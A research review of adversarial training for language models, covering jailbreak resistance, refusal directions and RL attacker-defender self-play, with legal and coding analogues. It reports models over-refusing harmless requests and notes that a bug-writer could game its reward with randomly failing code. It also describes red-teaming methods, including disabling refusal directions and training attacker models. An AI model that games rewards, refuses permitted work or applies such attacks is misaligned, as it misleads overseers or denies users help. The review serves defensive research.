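Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested whether trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could recover after starting to comply. They took openings of different lengths from 59 compliant answers and sampled eight continuations of each. The model trained with ASD refused or deflected more often than the one trained with DAT at every length above zero. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often with ASD than with DAT on two models, with little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but ASD still made the models refuse too many harmless requests.

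The comparison supports the distinction between entry and recovery, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback on the model's own answers, because the two methods also use different attacks. ASD trains on text attacks that it regenerates as the model changes, while DAT perturbs the embeddings of a fixed set of requests. Training on ASD's attacked prompts with fixed refusals would keep the adversary and remove only the feedback. The frozen copy also limits what ASD can teach, because training excludes any request the copy answers harmfully even without an attack.

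## How adversarial training changes a model's internal representations

Robust accuracy and refusal rates measure a model's outputs, but two models can give the same outputs and compute them differently. Some researchers have therefore compared the internal activations of models trained with and without an adversary. A change that noise or further training could not produce would be evidence that the adversary itself matters.

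### Features and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations (768 of them in GPT-2 Small). Researchers often treat a feature, such as "this word is a person's name", as a direction in the space of these numbers. If few features are active at once, a network can represent more features than the list has numbers by letting their directions overlap. This overlap, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

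Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversaries exploit the interference between overlapping features. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An adversary that shifts each of the others by 0.05 in the harmful direction shifts the feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the shifts had random signs instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and the feature would typically shift by about 0.035. Adversarial training should therefore push a model much more strongly to reduce the overlap than training on noise does.

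A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts the activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from z. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a version that minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x′ is the reconstruction and λ sets the pressure towards zeros. Each entry of z represents one candidate feature. If the reconstruction error is low with few active entries, a few features describe the activations well. That alone doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automatic scores for SAE features are no better for trained language models than for random ones.

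### Seven copies of GPT-2

Elimadi's experiment on GPT-2 Small compared one ordinary model with six trained against an adversary that shifts the token embeddings. All seven had the same starting weights, training text and number of updates, so none of these can explain their differences. The adversarial runs combined three limits on the size of the shift (5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length) with two weightings of the loss under attack.

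The main test was indirect object identification. For example, the model should prefer "Anna" to "Tom" after "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to". All seven models did so in at least 99.4% of prompts, so a loss of this skill can't explain their internal differences. Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but the ordinary model reached only 55.4%, close to guessing.

For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the adversarial run that resisted attacks best, which had the largest budget and the higher loss weight. Elimadi then used SAEs with 12,288 features, about 32 active per token, to decompose the activations at one point in each model.

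| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss under attack | 1.642 | 0.362 |
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| SAE features active at the relevant words | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features needed for 90% of the total attribution | 343 | 276 |

The SAE reconstruction error fell by only 2.7%, but the ranges from three SAE training seeds did not overlap. The number of active features fell by 26%, from 1,612 to 1,196. Attribution estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for the right name. These contributions did not become more concentrated among the active features, since 276 is 23% of 1,196 and 343 is 21% of 1,612. The adversarial models' representations also appeared simpler on a measure that does not use an SAE, the rate at which the variance of the activations falls from the largest directions to the smallest.

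### Circuits and the faithfulness threshold

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Elimadi treated GPT-2's attention heads and other processing blocks as 156 nodes joined by 32,491 edges, and looked for the smallest set of edges that reproduces the model's preference for the right name.

The test uses activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting activations in one run with saved activations from a run on a different input. The chosen edges carry values from the original prompt, and all other edges carry values from a prompt with the two names swapped. If Y is the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, the faithfulness of the circuit is

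F = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped)

For example, if Y is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the swapped one, a circuit with Y = 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 90%. Elimadi ranked the edges by estimated importance and tested sets of increasing size.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13% | −9% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
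| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

"Threshold-dependent" in the paper's title means that which model has the smaller circuit depends on the faithfulness required. At 70%, the ordinary model needs 512 edges and the adversarial one needs 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model needs 4,000 and the adversarial one 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. Elimadi counts a set of edges as a circuit only if its faithfulness is at least 85%. By that standard, the adversarial model's circuit is never larger, but its simpler representations give it a smaller circuit only at 90% and 95%.

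The fourfold and eightfold ratios overstate the difference. With 2,000 edges, the ordinary model is about one point short of 90%. The adversarial model reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but drops to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the adversarial model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, a ratio of two.

All six adversarial runs needed fewer edges than the ordinary run at both 90% and 95%. However, Elimadi compared all six with the same ordinary run, so if that run happened to have an unusually large circuit, every comparison would share the error. A separate pair of models trained on a different text collection is better evidence. In that pair, the adversarial model needed 1,000 edges instead of 4,000 at 90%, and 2,000 instead of 8,000 at 95%. The circuit tests used one set of 200 prompts, and Elimadi did not repeat the training with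 other seeds.

### What the matching leaves open

Matching the models on the main test left them unequal in other abilities, as well as in computation. On a second task, in which the model should prefer years later than a given one, the ordinary model scored 0.671 and the adversarially trained model scored 0.442. The adversarially trained model might have fewer active features partly because it lost abilities like this one.

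The experiment also has no random-noise run, so it can't separate the effect of the adversarial direction from the effect of adding any noise at all. A control could shift the embeddings in random directions at several noise levels.

Results from other networks suggest that such a control could matter. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks on a synthetic task with different amounts of dropout and no adversary. Dropout cut their measure of the number of features by up to half, although it also lowered accuracy.

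When researchers alter an image to raise an ordinary image classifier's score for some class, the result usually looks like a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained classifier, the altered image begins to resemble the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same resemblance in a network trained on images with Gaussian noise. But their method also averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of each image at test time, so noise in training may not be sufficient. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, report this resemblance in networks trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient, so explicit regularisation can also produce a change that researchers first noticed under adversarial training.

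### Why features disappear, and when they don't

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop features that small perturbations can easily overwhelm. The experiment used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstructs them. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest, the ordinary network kept all 100 features.

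The result is clear, but the set-up made it likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature. Random noise of that length would change each feature by about 0.1, which might also make some weak features not worth keeping. The experiment did not include a random-noise control.

Adversarial training can increase or reduce the number of features a network uses. Bereska and colleagues count effective features as e^H, where H is the entropy of the features' shares of total activation. Four features with equal shares count as 4, while one with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. PGD training roughly doubled this number in some networks trained to distinguish two classes, and cut it by up to 60% in some trained to distinguish ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska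 and colleagues suggest that networks add features for defence if they have spare capacity and otherwise have to prune them.

This could explain the fall in GPT-2 Small, a small network with a hard task. But the effect also varied between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and some late layers gained up to four times as many. Elimadi's SAEs covered only one point in GPT-2, so the number of features may have changed differently elsewhere in the network.

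### The representation of refusal in Llama 2

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: Meta's released model, one fine-tuned further with an adversary that perturbed the embeddings, and one fine-tuned further with an adversary that perturbed the activations at the fourth layer. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with harmless ones and recorded the difference in activations for each pair near the middle of the network. They used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation each explains.

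| Version | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding adversary | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent adversary | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Fine-tuning against the latent adversary concentrated the representation of refusal in two directions, mostly by strengthening the second. Fine-tuning against the embedding adversary did not, so adversarial fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, and the layer under attack appears to matter. An adversary chose the perturbations to raise the loss, although Abbas and colleagues call them "noise". They did not train a version on random perturbations or give one the same fine-tuning without an adversary.

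The effects on robustness were mixed. Abbas and colleagues disabled a refusal direction inside each model and measured how often the model still refused harmful requests. When they used the released model's direction, both adversarially trained versions refused somewhat more often than the released model did. When they used each model's own direction, the refusal rate was 38% for the version trained with the embedding adversary, 20% for the released model and 17% for the version trained with the latent adversary. They treat the latent version as clearly weaker than the released model, but the gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.4, so it could be chance. The embedding version's advantage is much too large to be chance. Disabling the latent version's direction also reduced refusals in the other two models more than disabling their own directions did, which fits the idea that concentration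 makes refusal easier to isolate.

A model's representation of refusal can become concentrated without an adversary. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links this concentration, in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, to training on refusals that start with the same words, which push the activations in similar directions. More varied openings were associated with a more spread-out representation and refusals that were harder to disable. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three language models in three ways without an adversary, and the refusal directions also differed between methods in every model. Two of the methods used the same prompts, but one added written reasoning before the answer. A comparison meant to isolate the adversary's effect on refusal would therefore need the same answers and the same loss in both arms.

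### Cause or side effect

Simpler representations might make a model robust, or adversarial training might produce simplicity and robustness independently. The same ambiguity arises with representational collapse in fine-tuning. Correlation can't distinguish the two explanations, as Elimadi's seven GPT-2 models show. The more robust the model, the fewer features were active on the main task, without exception. But scores on the second task fell almost in step with the feature count, so the count correlates with lost ability nearly as well as with robustness. Reconstruction error tracks robustness less closely. Two of the adversarial models were almost equally robust, yet their errors differed by about 70% of the gap in error between the ordinary model and the most robust one.

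In toy networks, researchers can control superposition by changing how often features are active. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. These results are good evidence of a causal link in toy networks, although changing how often features are active also changes the data. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so superposition is probably not the only cause. Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in real models. Sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a robust ResNet-18's activations more easily, but that only shows that the representation changed along with the robustness.

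One useful intervention would be to train GPT-2 without an adversary but penalise the number of active features until it matches the robust model's. If the rise in loss under attack then fell from 1.64 towards 0.36, simpler representations would be a cause of robustness. The reverse experiment would keep the adversary but hold the number of active features at the ordinary model's level. If the model became just as robust, the reduction in features would be a side effect. Both experiments would have to check performance on clean text, since a damaged model may also have fewer features.

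Researchers could also copy activations from the robust GPT-2 into the ordinary one during an attack, using the procedure in *Weight Patching* (2026), which copies activations from a specialised model into its base model while both process the same input. This would show at which layer the protection takes effect, but it would transfer everything the robust model had computed up to that layer, not just the simpler representation. A more precise test would transfer only selected features, which requires knowing which features in the two models correspond. Elimadi's separately trained SAEs don't provide that information. Bereska and colleagues propose training one SAE jointly on both kinds of model, which would let researchers compare the features directly.

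## Live and fixed attackers in safety training

An adversary that rewrites prompts can't directly follow a gradient, as one that shifts pixels, embeddings or activations can, because it has to replace whole words. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, a defending model answers it, and a judge model scores the result. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the kinds of prompt that earned high rewards. The attacker has to preserve the intent of the request it rewrites, and this constraint replaces the budget ε.

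### The reward for each side

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to try to fool the defender. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender.

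The defender gains a point for a harmless answer and loses one for a harmful answer. It gains another point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite. (The reward sizes are adjustable; this example uses one point each for simplicity.) The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, plus a bonus if its prompt stays as harmful or harmless as the original request. Both roles also receive a reward for correct formatting.

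The harmless prompts discourage blanket refusal, because a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful prompts but 0 on harmless ones. A defender that judges every prompt correctly scores 2 on both.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate models for the attacker and defender. They object to making the two models' rewards exact opposites because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish. In their method, the attacker wins only if the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

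Liu and colleagues justify training both sides with a theorem that every answer the defender gives is safe at Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the defender gave an unsafe answer, which scores −1, to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's expected score at equilibrium could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by always refusing, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

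The theorem doesn't show that self-play reaches an equilibrium, or that a fixed attacker would lead to a worse defender. Paulus and colleagues point out that the best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses prompts. If a defender could learn each answer separately, a fixed attacker with some chance of writing each possible prompt would be enough. In practice, a defender trains on a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the attacker determines which ones.

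### What a live attacker might add

A defender trained against a live attacker may improve simply because it was trained on attacks, or because those attacks were more varied than a fixed source would supply. It may also improve because the attacker adapts and keeps finding the weaknesses this particular defender still has.

Adaptation could matter because reinforcement learning can depend on differences in reward between answers. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four of eight answers are safe, the update favours those four, but if all eight earn the same reward, it favours none. A fixed attacker therefore stops being useful once the defender always beats it, while a live one can find prompts that still draw both safe and unsafe answers.

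Telling these explanations apart requires at least three training runs: one on plain requests, one with a fixed attacker, and one with a live attacker whose attacks are no more varied than the fixed attacker's.

### Self-play and the defender-only run

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its refusals removed. They compared self-play with a "defender-only" run, both with and without extra training on ordinary chat examples. They used nine measures of safety on harmful requests, two of compliance with harmless ones, and AlpacaEval for general answer quality.

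The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. The attack columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. The harmless requests were written to look like jailbreaks.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
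| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only, with chat examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with chat examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Without chat examples, self-play beat the defender-only run on at least eight of the nine safety measures for each of the four standard models. Some of that advantage may come from refusing more often. On Llama, self-play cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 34.5% to 14.0%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 95.2% to 85.2%.

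The advantage was less consistent in the full method, which includes chat examples. Self-play did better on eight of the nine measures for the 3-billion-parameter model and seven for the largest, but only three for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for Llama. For those last two models, it was still clearly better on WildJailbreak and slightly better on another set of attacks, but slightly worse on HarmBench. Liu and colleagues highlight the largest model's average relative safety gain of 17.3% over the defender-only run.

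The self-play paper describes its defender-only run as training against static attacks, but the prompts in that run appear to have been plain requests. All the training prompts came from the plain parts of WildJailbreak, whose rewritten attacks were reserved for testing, and the defender-only run had no attacker to rewrite the prompts. The run is therefore closer to a control with no adversary than to one with a frozen adversary. Self-play may have done better because its defender saw rewritten requests at all, which would also help explain why its advantage was most consistent on WildJailbreak, where the test attacks are rewritten requests too.

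### Data and computation

Self-play increased the number of training samples by about 50%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the new adversarial prompts. The way they divided the prompts suggests that the extra samples were the attacks the model wrote. Of every 100 requests, 50 went straight to the defender and 50 went through the attacker first. The defender answered 100 prompts, as it would have in the defender-only run, but the model also trained on the 50 attacks it had written, for a total of 150 samples.

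If so, the defender answered the same number of prompts in both runs, but the self-play model also practised writing attacks. This might help it recognise them, since both roles share the same weights. Self-play training also took 44–48% longer (2 hours 43 minutes on Llama, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes). With chat examples, the times were almost equal on Llama, but self-play still took 15% longer on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

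Extending the defender-only run by half would test whether the gain comes from extra training. Using an untrained copy of the model to rewrite half of the requests would test whether the attacker needs to learn.

### Two experiments with a fixed attacker

Paulus and colleagues ran something close to that second test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their fixed attacker learned to format its output correctly, but its attacks did not become more successful. The table lists attack success rates. DAN is another collection of jailbreak prompts.

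| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Live attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Live attacker, answers scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Live attacker, no weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training with a fixed attacker achieved 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Using a live attacker instead halved the number of attacks that still succeeded on WildJailbreak, with little change in general usefulness. Removing either of two other parts of the method did more damage than using a fixed attacker. One is having the judge pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately. The other is generating the training text with a running average of each model's weights.

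This is better evidence for adaptation than the defender-only comparison, because both defenders trained on rewritten prompts. But an attacker that learns may also write stronger or more varied prompts, which could help a defender even if the attacks weren't adapted to it. The ablation table also leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which could account for some of the difference in safety.

Wen and colleagues do report those refusals. They first trained an attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, then either froze it or kept training it against the defender. In a third run, they trained the defender on plain harmful requests. All three runs used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

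| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Plain requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Live attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

Training with the live attacker produced a defender that was easier to attack but more useful than the one trained with the fixed attacker. The defender trained on plain requests resisted attacks well, but it refused half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Training with the fixed attacker removed most of those refusals without making attacks more successful. The live attacker's further gain in usefulness may reflect a different balance between refusing and answering, since attack success rose by 7.1 points while the share of harmless requests answered rose by 5.2. Raising the fixed run's penalty for refusing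 harmless requests might have produced a similar defender.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from frozen critics in debate training, and Kim found no reliable benefit from live competition in legal argument.

### Frozen attackers with access to the defender

A frozen attacker can still adapt each attack if it can test drafts on the current defender, much as PGD searches against the network's current weights.

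At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) compared a live attacker with both kinds of frozen attacker. They call their method self-play, although the attacker and defender are separate models. The live attacker started as an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker tried to make the defender break higher-priority instructions, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN.

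| Attacker | Tests drafts on the defender | Learns during training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | No |
| Frozen, with access | Yes | No |
| Live | Yes | Yes |

Wallace and colleagues measured the defenders' average robustness on held-out tests of this kind of attack. It rose fastest and ended highest with the live attacker. Robustness was lower with the frozen attacker with access, even though that attacker could already tailor its prompts to the current defender. This is evidence that the attacker's learning adds something beyond searching for each attack separately.

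Only the live attacker trains, so the comparison does not equalise the attackers' strength or the computation used on them. Later versions of the live attacker were generally better at breaking every version of the defender, including earlier ones, so much of what it learned was general skill rather than a response to the latest defender. An attacker trained in advance and then frozen might have the same skill, and would be a stronger control than a frozen model that has only been given instructions.

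Replaying a live attacker's prompts would separate the effect of adaptation from the effects of strength and variety. Researchers could record every prompt that the attacker wrote for one defender, then train a second defender on the recording. The attacks would be equally strong and varied, but the attacker would not have responded to the second defender's mistakes. The second defender should start from a different model so that the two don't make the same mistakes. Researchers could then compare it with a defender trained from that same model against a live attacker.

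### Whether variety explains the difference

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive. In a sample of about 250 attacks, 86.3% relied mainly on the same tactic, compared with 29.8% for the most common tactic in self-play. The effective number of tactics, an entropy-based count like the one Bereska and colleagues used for features, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. A changing defender can therefore keep an attacker's tactics varied, and this variety may explain some of the benefit of adaptation.

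However, a frozen attacker should be compared with a model that has had no attack training, and such a model isn't necessarily repetitive. On a measure of diversity based on differences in meaning, the untrained model's attacks scored 0.832 and the self-play attacker's scored 0.866, only 4% higher. Frozen attackers may therefore fall behind more because their attacks are weak than because they are repetitive.

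Defenders trained against more varied attacks weren't always safer either. In Self-RedTeam, both roles normally write private reasoning before their output. Removing this reasoning produced the least varied attacks, but on the 3-billion-parameter model it also lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 51.0% to 31.6%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the defender also lost its private reasoning and answered fewer harmless requests (89.2% instead of 94.8%). Hu and colleagues' experiment with generated requests is better evidence that broader data can help, although they also selected those requests for difficulty.

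Wallace and colleagues found that a live opponent isn't always enough to keep attacks varied. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though both sides were learning. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to look for attacks suited to each. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them. Because the defenders were frozen, this variety came from the differences between them rather than from adaptation.

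## Competition and harder material in legal and coding self-play

A live attacker gives a defending model harder prompts and also turns training into a contest. Safety researchers usually introduced the two together. Kim tried to separate their effects in the experiment on legal argument. Two training runs used the same difficult cases, but only one had a live adversary and a reward for surviving its rebuttal.

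### The survival reward

Each case in the curriculum came with an attack from the opposing side, such as an argument that the facts don't satisfy some element of the claim, that a precedent doesn't apply, or that the court should exclude a piece of evidence. The case also included a diagnosis of the weak points and a strategy for defending them. The student model drafted an argument and earned rewards for citing the right statutes and precedents, covering the legal elements of the case, and following a set format.

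In the competitive run, the adversary then wrote a rebuttal, and the student earned a further reward if its argument survived. A citation verifier checked the authorities both sides cited, and any invented authority scored zero. Kim wanted verified citations, not fluent writing, to decide the winner.

Both runs used the prepared attacks, so comparing them shows only whether adding the contest helps, not whether training on hard cases helps more than training on ordinary ones.

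### Five tests and one untied case

Kim ran four tests, then a follow-up pilot with a stronger adversary. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's output that is correct) with recall (the share of the correct material that the model outputs).

| Test | Competitive run compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Main held-out score | Small difference, with an interval that includes zero |
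| F1, two pairs of runs with different random seeds | +0.0042 and +0.0068 |
| Score retained after an attack, 18 cases | About 29% higher |
| Score retained after an attack, 29 cases | 0.0069 lower |
| Blinded judge | 28 wins, 29 losses, 9 ties |
| Blinded judge, stronger adversary | 32 wins, 32 losses, 2 ties |

Kim at first recorded the two F1 differences as a small but reproducible advantage. Neither difference was significant, and if competition had no effect, two independent differences would both still be positive a quarter of the time.

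The 29% advantage disappeared when Kim enlarged the set from 18 cases to 29. The two models tied on 28 of them. The competitive model's average score was 0.0069 lower, so it scored 0.2 lower on the remaining case (29 × 0.0069). Kim's confidence interval runs from −0.021 to 0, which is what resampling the cases would give. A random resample includes the untied case about once on average and rarely more than three times, and three times −0.0069 is −0.021.

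The small sample can't fully explain the 29%, though Kim attributes the figure to it. In the larger set, the only untied case favoured the control, so the competitive model did better on none. If that set included the original 18 cases, their scores must have changed between the two measurements. The retained scores were also very low, averaging 0.051 for the competitive model and 0.058 for the control, so both models may have scored zero in many of the ties.

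### What 64 decided comparisons can detect

In the pilot, the competitive model won 32 of the 64 comparisons that had a winner. The standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 64), or 0.0625, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is roughly 38% to 62%. The first blinded test, with 28 wins in 57, gives about 36% to 62%. Kim reports p-values of about 1 for both tests because the results were as close to even as they could be, but the true effect may still differ from zero.

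A result would have needed at least 41 wins out of 64 to be significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The next table shows how often a real advantage would have produced that many wins, and how many decided comparisons would be needed to detect the advantage 80% of the time.

| True win rate of the competitive model | Chance of a significant result with 64 comparisons | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance |
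|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | About 780 |
| 60% | 30% | About 190 |
| 65% | 61% | About 85 |

The pilot would therefore have missed a true win rate of 60% about seven times out of ten. Pooling both blinded tests gives 60 wins in 121 and an interval of about 41% to 58%, although the two tests used different adversaries. A large benefit from this training method is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. Kim calls the study underpowered and recommends repeating it with at least five seeds, a main measure chosen in advance, and a second subject area.

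### How survival became recall

Kim based the survival score on the overlap between the authorities in the student's argument and a list of "gold" authorities for the case. The rebuttal was supposed to lower this score, but a competent opponent cites opposing law and rarely cites the authorities that support the other side.

A simplified version of the score shows the problem. Suppose a case has four gold authorities and the student cites three of them, for a recall of 0.75. If the adversary also cites one of those three, the student gets credit for only two of the four and scores 0.5. If the adversary cites three precedents for its own side, none of them is on the gold list, so the student's score stays equal to its recall of 0.75, however good the rebuttal was.

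An earlier version of the adversary cited gold authorities about 32% of the time, so the score appeared to be working. A manual check of two cases, in which the adversary cited no gold authorities, showed Kim that it was drifting out of its role and arguing partly for the student's side.

The experiment therefore probably did not test competition. When the adversary stayed in role, the survival reward only gave the student more credit for citing the expected authorities, which the other rewards already encouraged. When the adversary drifted out of role, the student could lose reward because the adversary happened to cite the same statute. The student did not gain in either case by preparing for a good rebuttal. As expected for two models trained on nearly the same reward, they performed about equally.

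The adversary grew stronger over the rounds of training, with its verified citations rising from 56 to 62, but this doesn't remove the doubt. If the additional citations were to opposing law, they couldn't affect the student's reward. Kim replaced the faulty score with the blinded judge when evaluating the models, but doesn't describe fixing the training reward. Although the blinded evaluation is therefore fair, training may never have rewarded the models for competing. A better test would base the reward on a judge who reads both the argument and the rebuttal, as in debate training.

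*ASP2LJ* (2025), an earlier legal self-play system that Kim's paper discusses, reports a benefit but doesn't isolate competition either. Two lawyer models argue cases that GPT-4o generated from Chinese statutes. GPT-4o scores several versions of each speech, and training moves the lawyers towards the best version and away from the worst. A judge model reads the lawyers' arguments before deciding real cases. On 120 rare cases, the F1 score for naming the relevant statutes was 0.127 with the full system and 0.114 without the lawyers' training. Removing that training also removes the generated cases and the feedback from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The reward depends on the quality of each speech, not on which lawyer wins, so the gain might have appeared without an opponent.

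### Kim's coding study

Kim sees the legal result as confirming an earlier programming study, *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), and concludes from both that the benefit comes from a verifiable environment, not from competition. In the programming study, four AI teachers (Claude, Codex, Grok and Gemini) first competed to solve coding problems. A program ranked them by running their code against tests, which avoided relying on a language model that might favour its own answers. After correcting their own mistakes, all four solved 99–100% of the standard problems. On harder competition problems, Gemini solved 77%, Claude and Codex 69% each, and Grok 50%.

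The teachers then built a joint curriculum for a student, Qwen2.5-Coder. The student either imitated the teachers' verified solutions or wrote its own solutions and received a reward when those passed the tests.

| Student's training | Competition problems solved, of 68 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.9% |
| Imitating the teachers' solutions | 2 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with tests | 6 at its peak | 8.8% |

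Kim describes the rise from 5.9% to 8.8% as a relative gain of 49%, but this is two more problems solved, measured at the best point reached during training. Imitation's loss is also a difference of two problems. The drop in accuracy from 76.7% to 72.7% on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, is better evidence that imitation can harm a capable student.

The comparison varies how the student learns from the curriculum and gives some evidence for learning from tests instead of imitation. It provides little evidence about the effect of competition, because no run removed it. The teachers competed only for a ranking that didn't affect the student's main results, and the student never faced an opponent.

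### Bugs that change with the model

Other coding experiments come closer to separating the effect of competition from that of harder material. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one 32-billion-parameter model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. Self-play raised the model's scores on two software-repair benchmarks by 10.4 and 7.8 points.

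For a valid bug, the model's reward as bug-writer was

1 − 1.8s

where s is the share of repair attempts that succeeded. If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.55, and if six succeed, it is −0.35. The bug-writer therefore gains when the repairer struggles, but a bug that nobody or everybody can repair earns −0.8.

In one control, Wei and colleagues removed this opposition by giving every valid bug the same reward, however hard it was to repair. Performance on 1,231 tasks hardly changed. They suggest that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn what makes a bug suitably difficult. In another control, the model only practised repairing a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play, and it did worse than with full self-play.

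New bugs from a changing model seem to have helped, while the incentive to defeat the repairer did not. The second control is harder to interpret than the first because it also removed the model's practice at writing bugs. To insert a bug, the model has to explore the software and learn how its tests work, which may itself improve its repairs.

Wei and colleagues also explain why a stronger incentive could be harmful. A clever bug-writer could hide code that fails at random, at the rate that earns the most reward, and the repairer would learn nothing. As with Kim's survival score, the reward would no longer measure what its designers intended.

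In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared a live bug-writer with a frozen one. They tested the repairer on 508 bugs made by people, by language models, or by people editing a model's code. In some runs, they mixed "reference" bugs similar to the test bugs into training or rewarded the bug-writer for producing bugs that resembled the reference bugs.

| Bug-writer | Reference bugs in training | Reward for resemblance | Bugs repaired |
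|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Yes | No | 27.9% |
| Live | No | No | 29.1% |
| Live | Yes | No | 29.5% |
| Live | No | Yes | 30.9% |
| Live | Yes | Yes | 36.1% |

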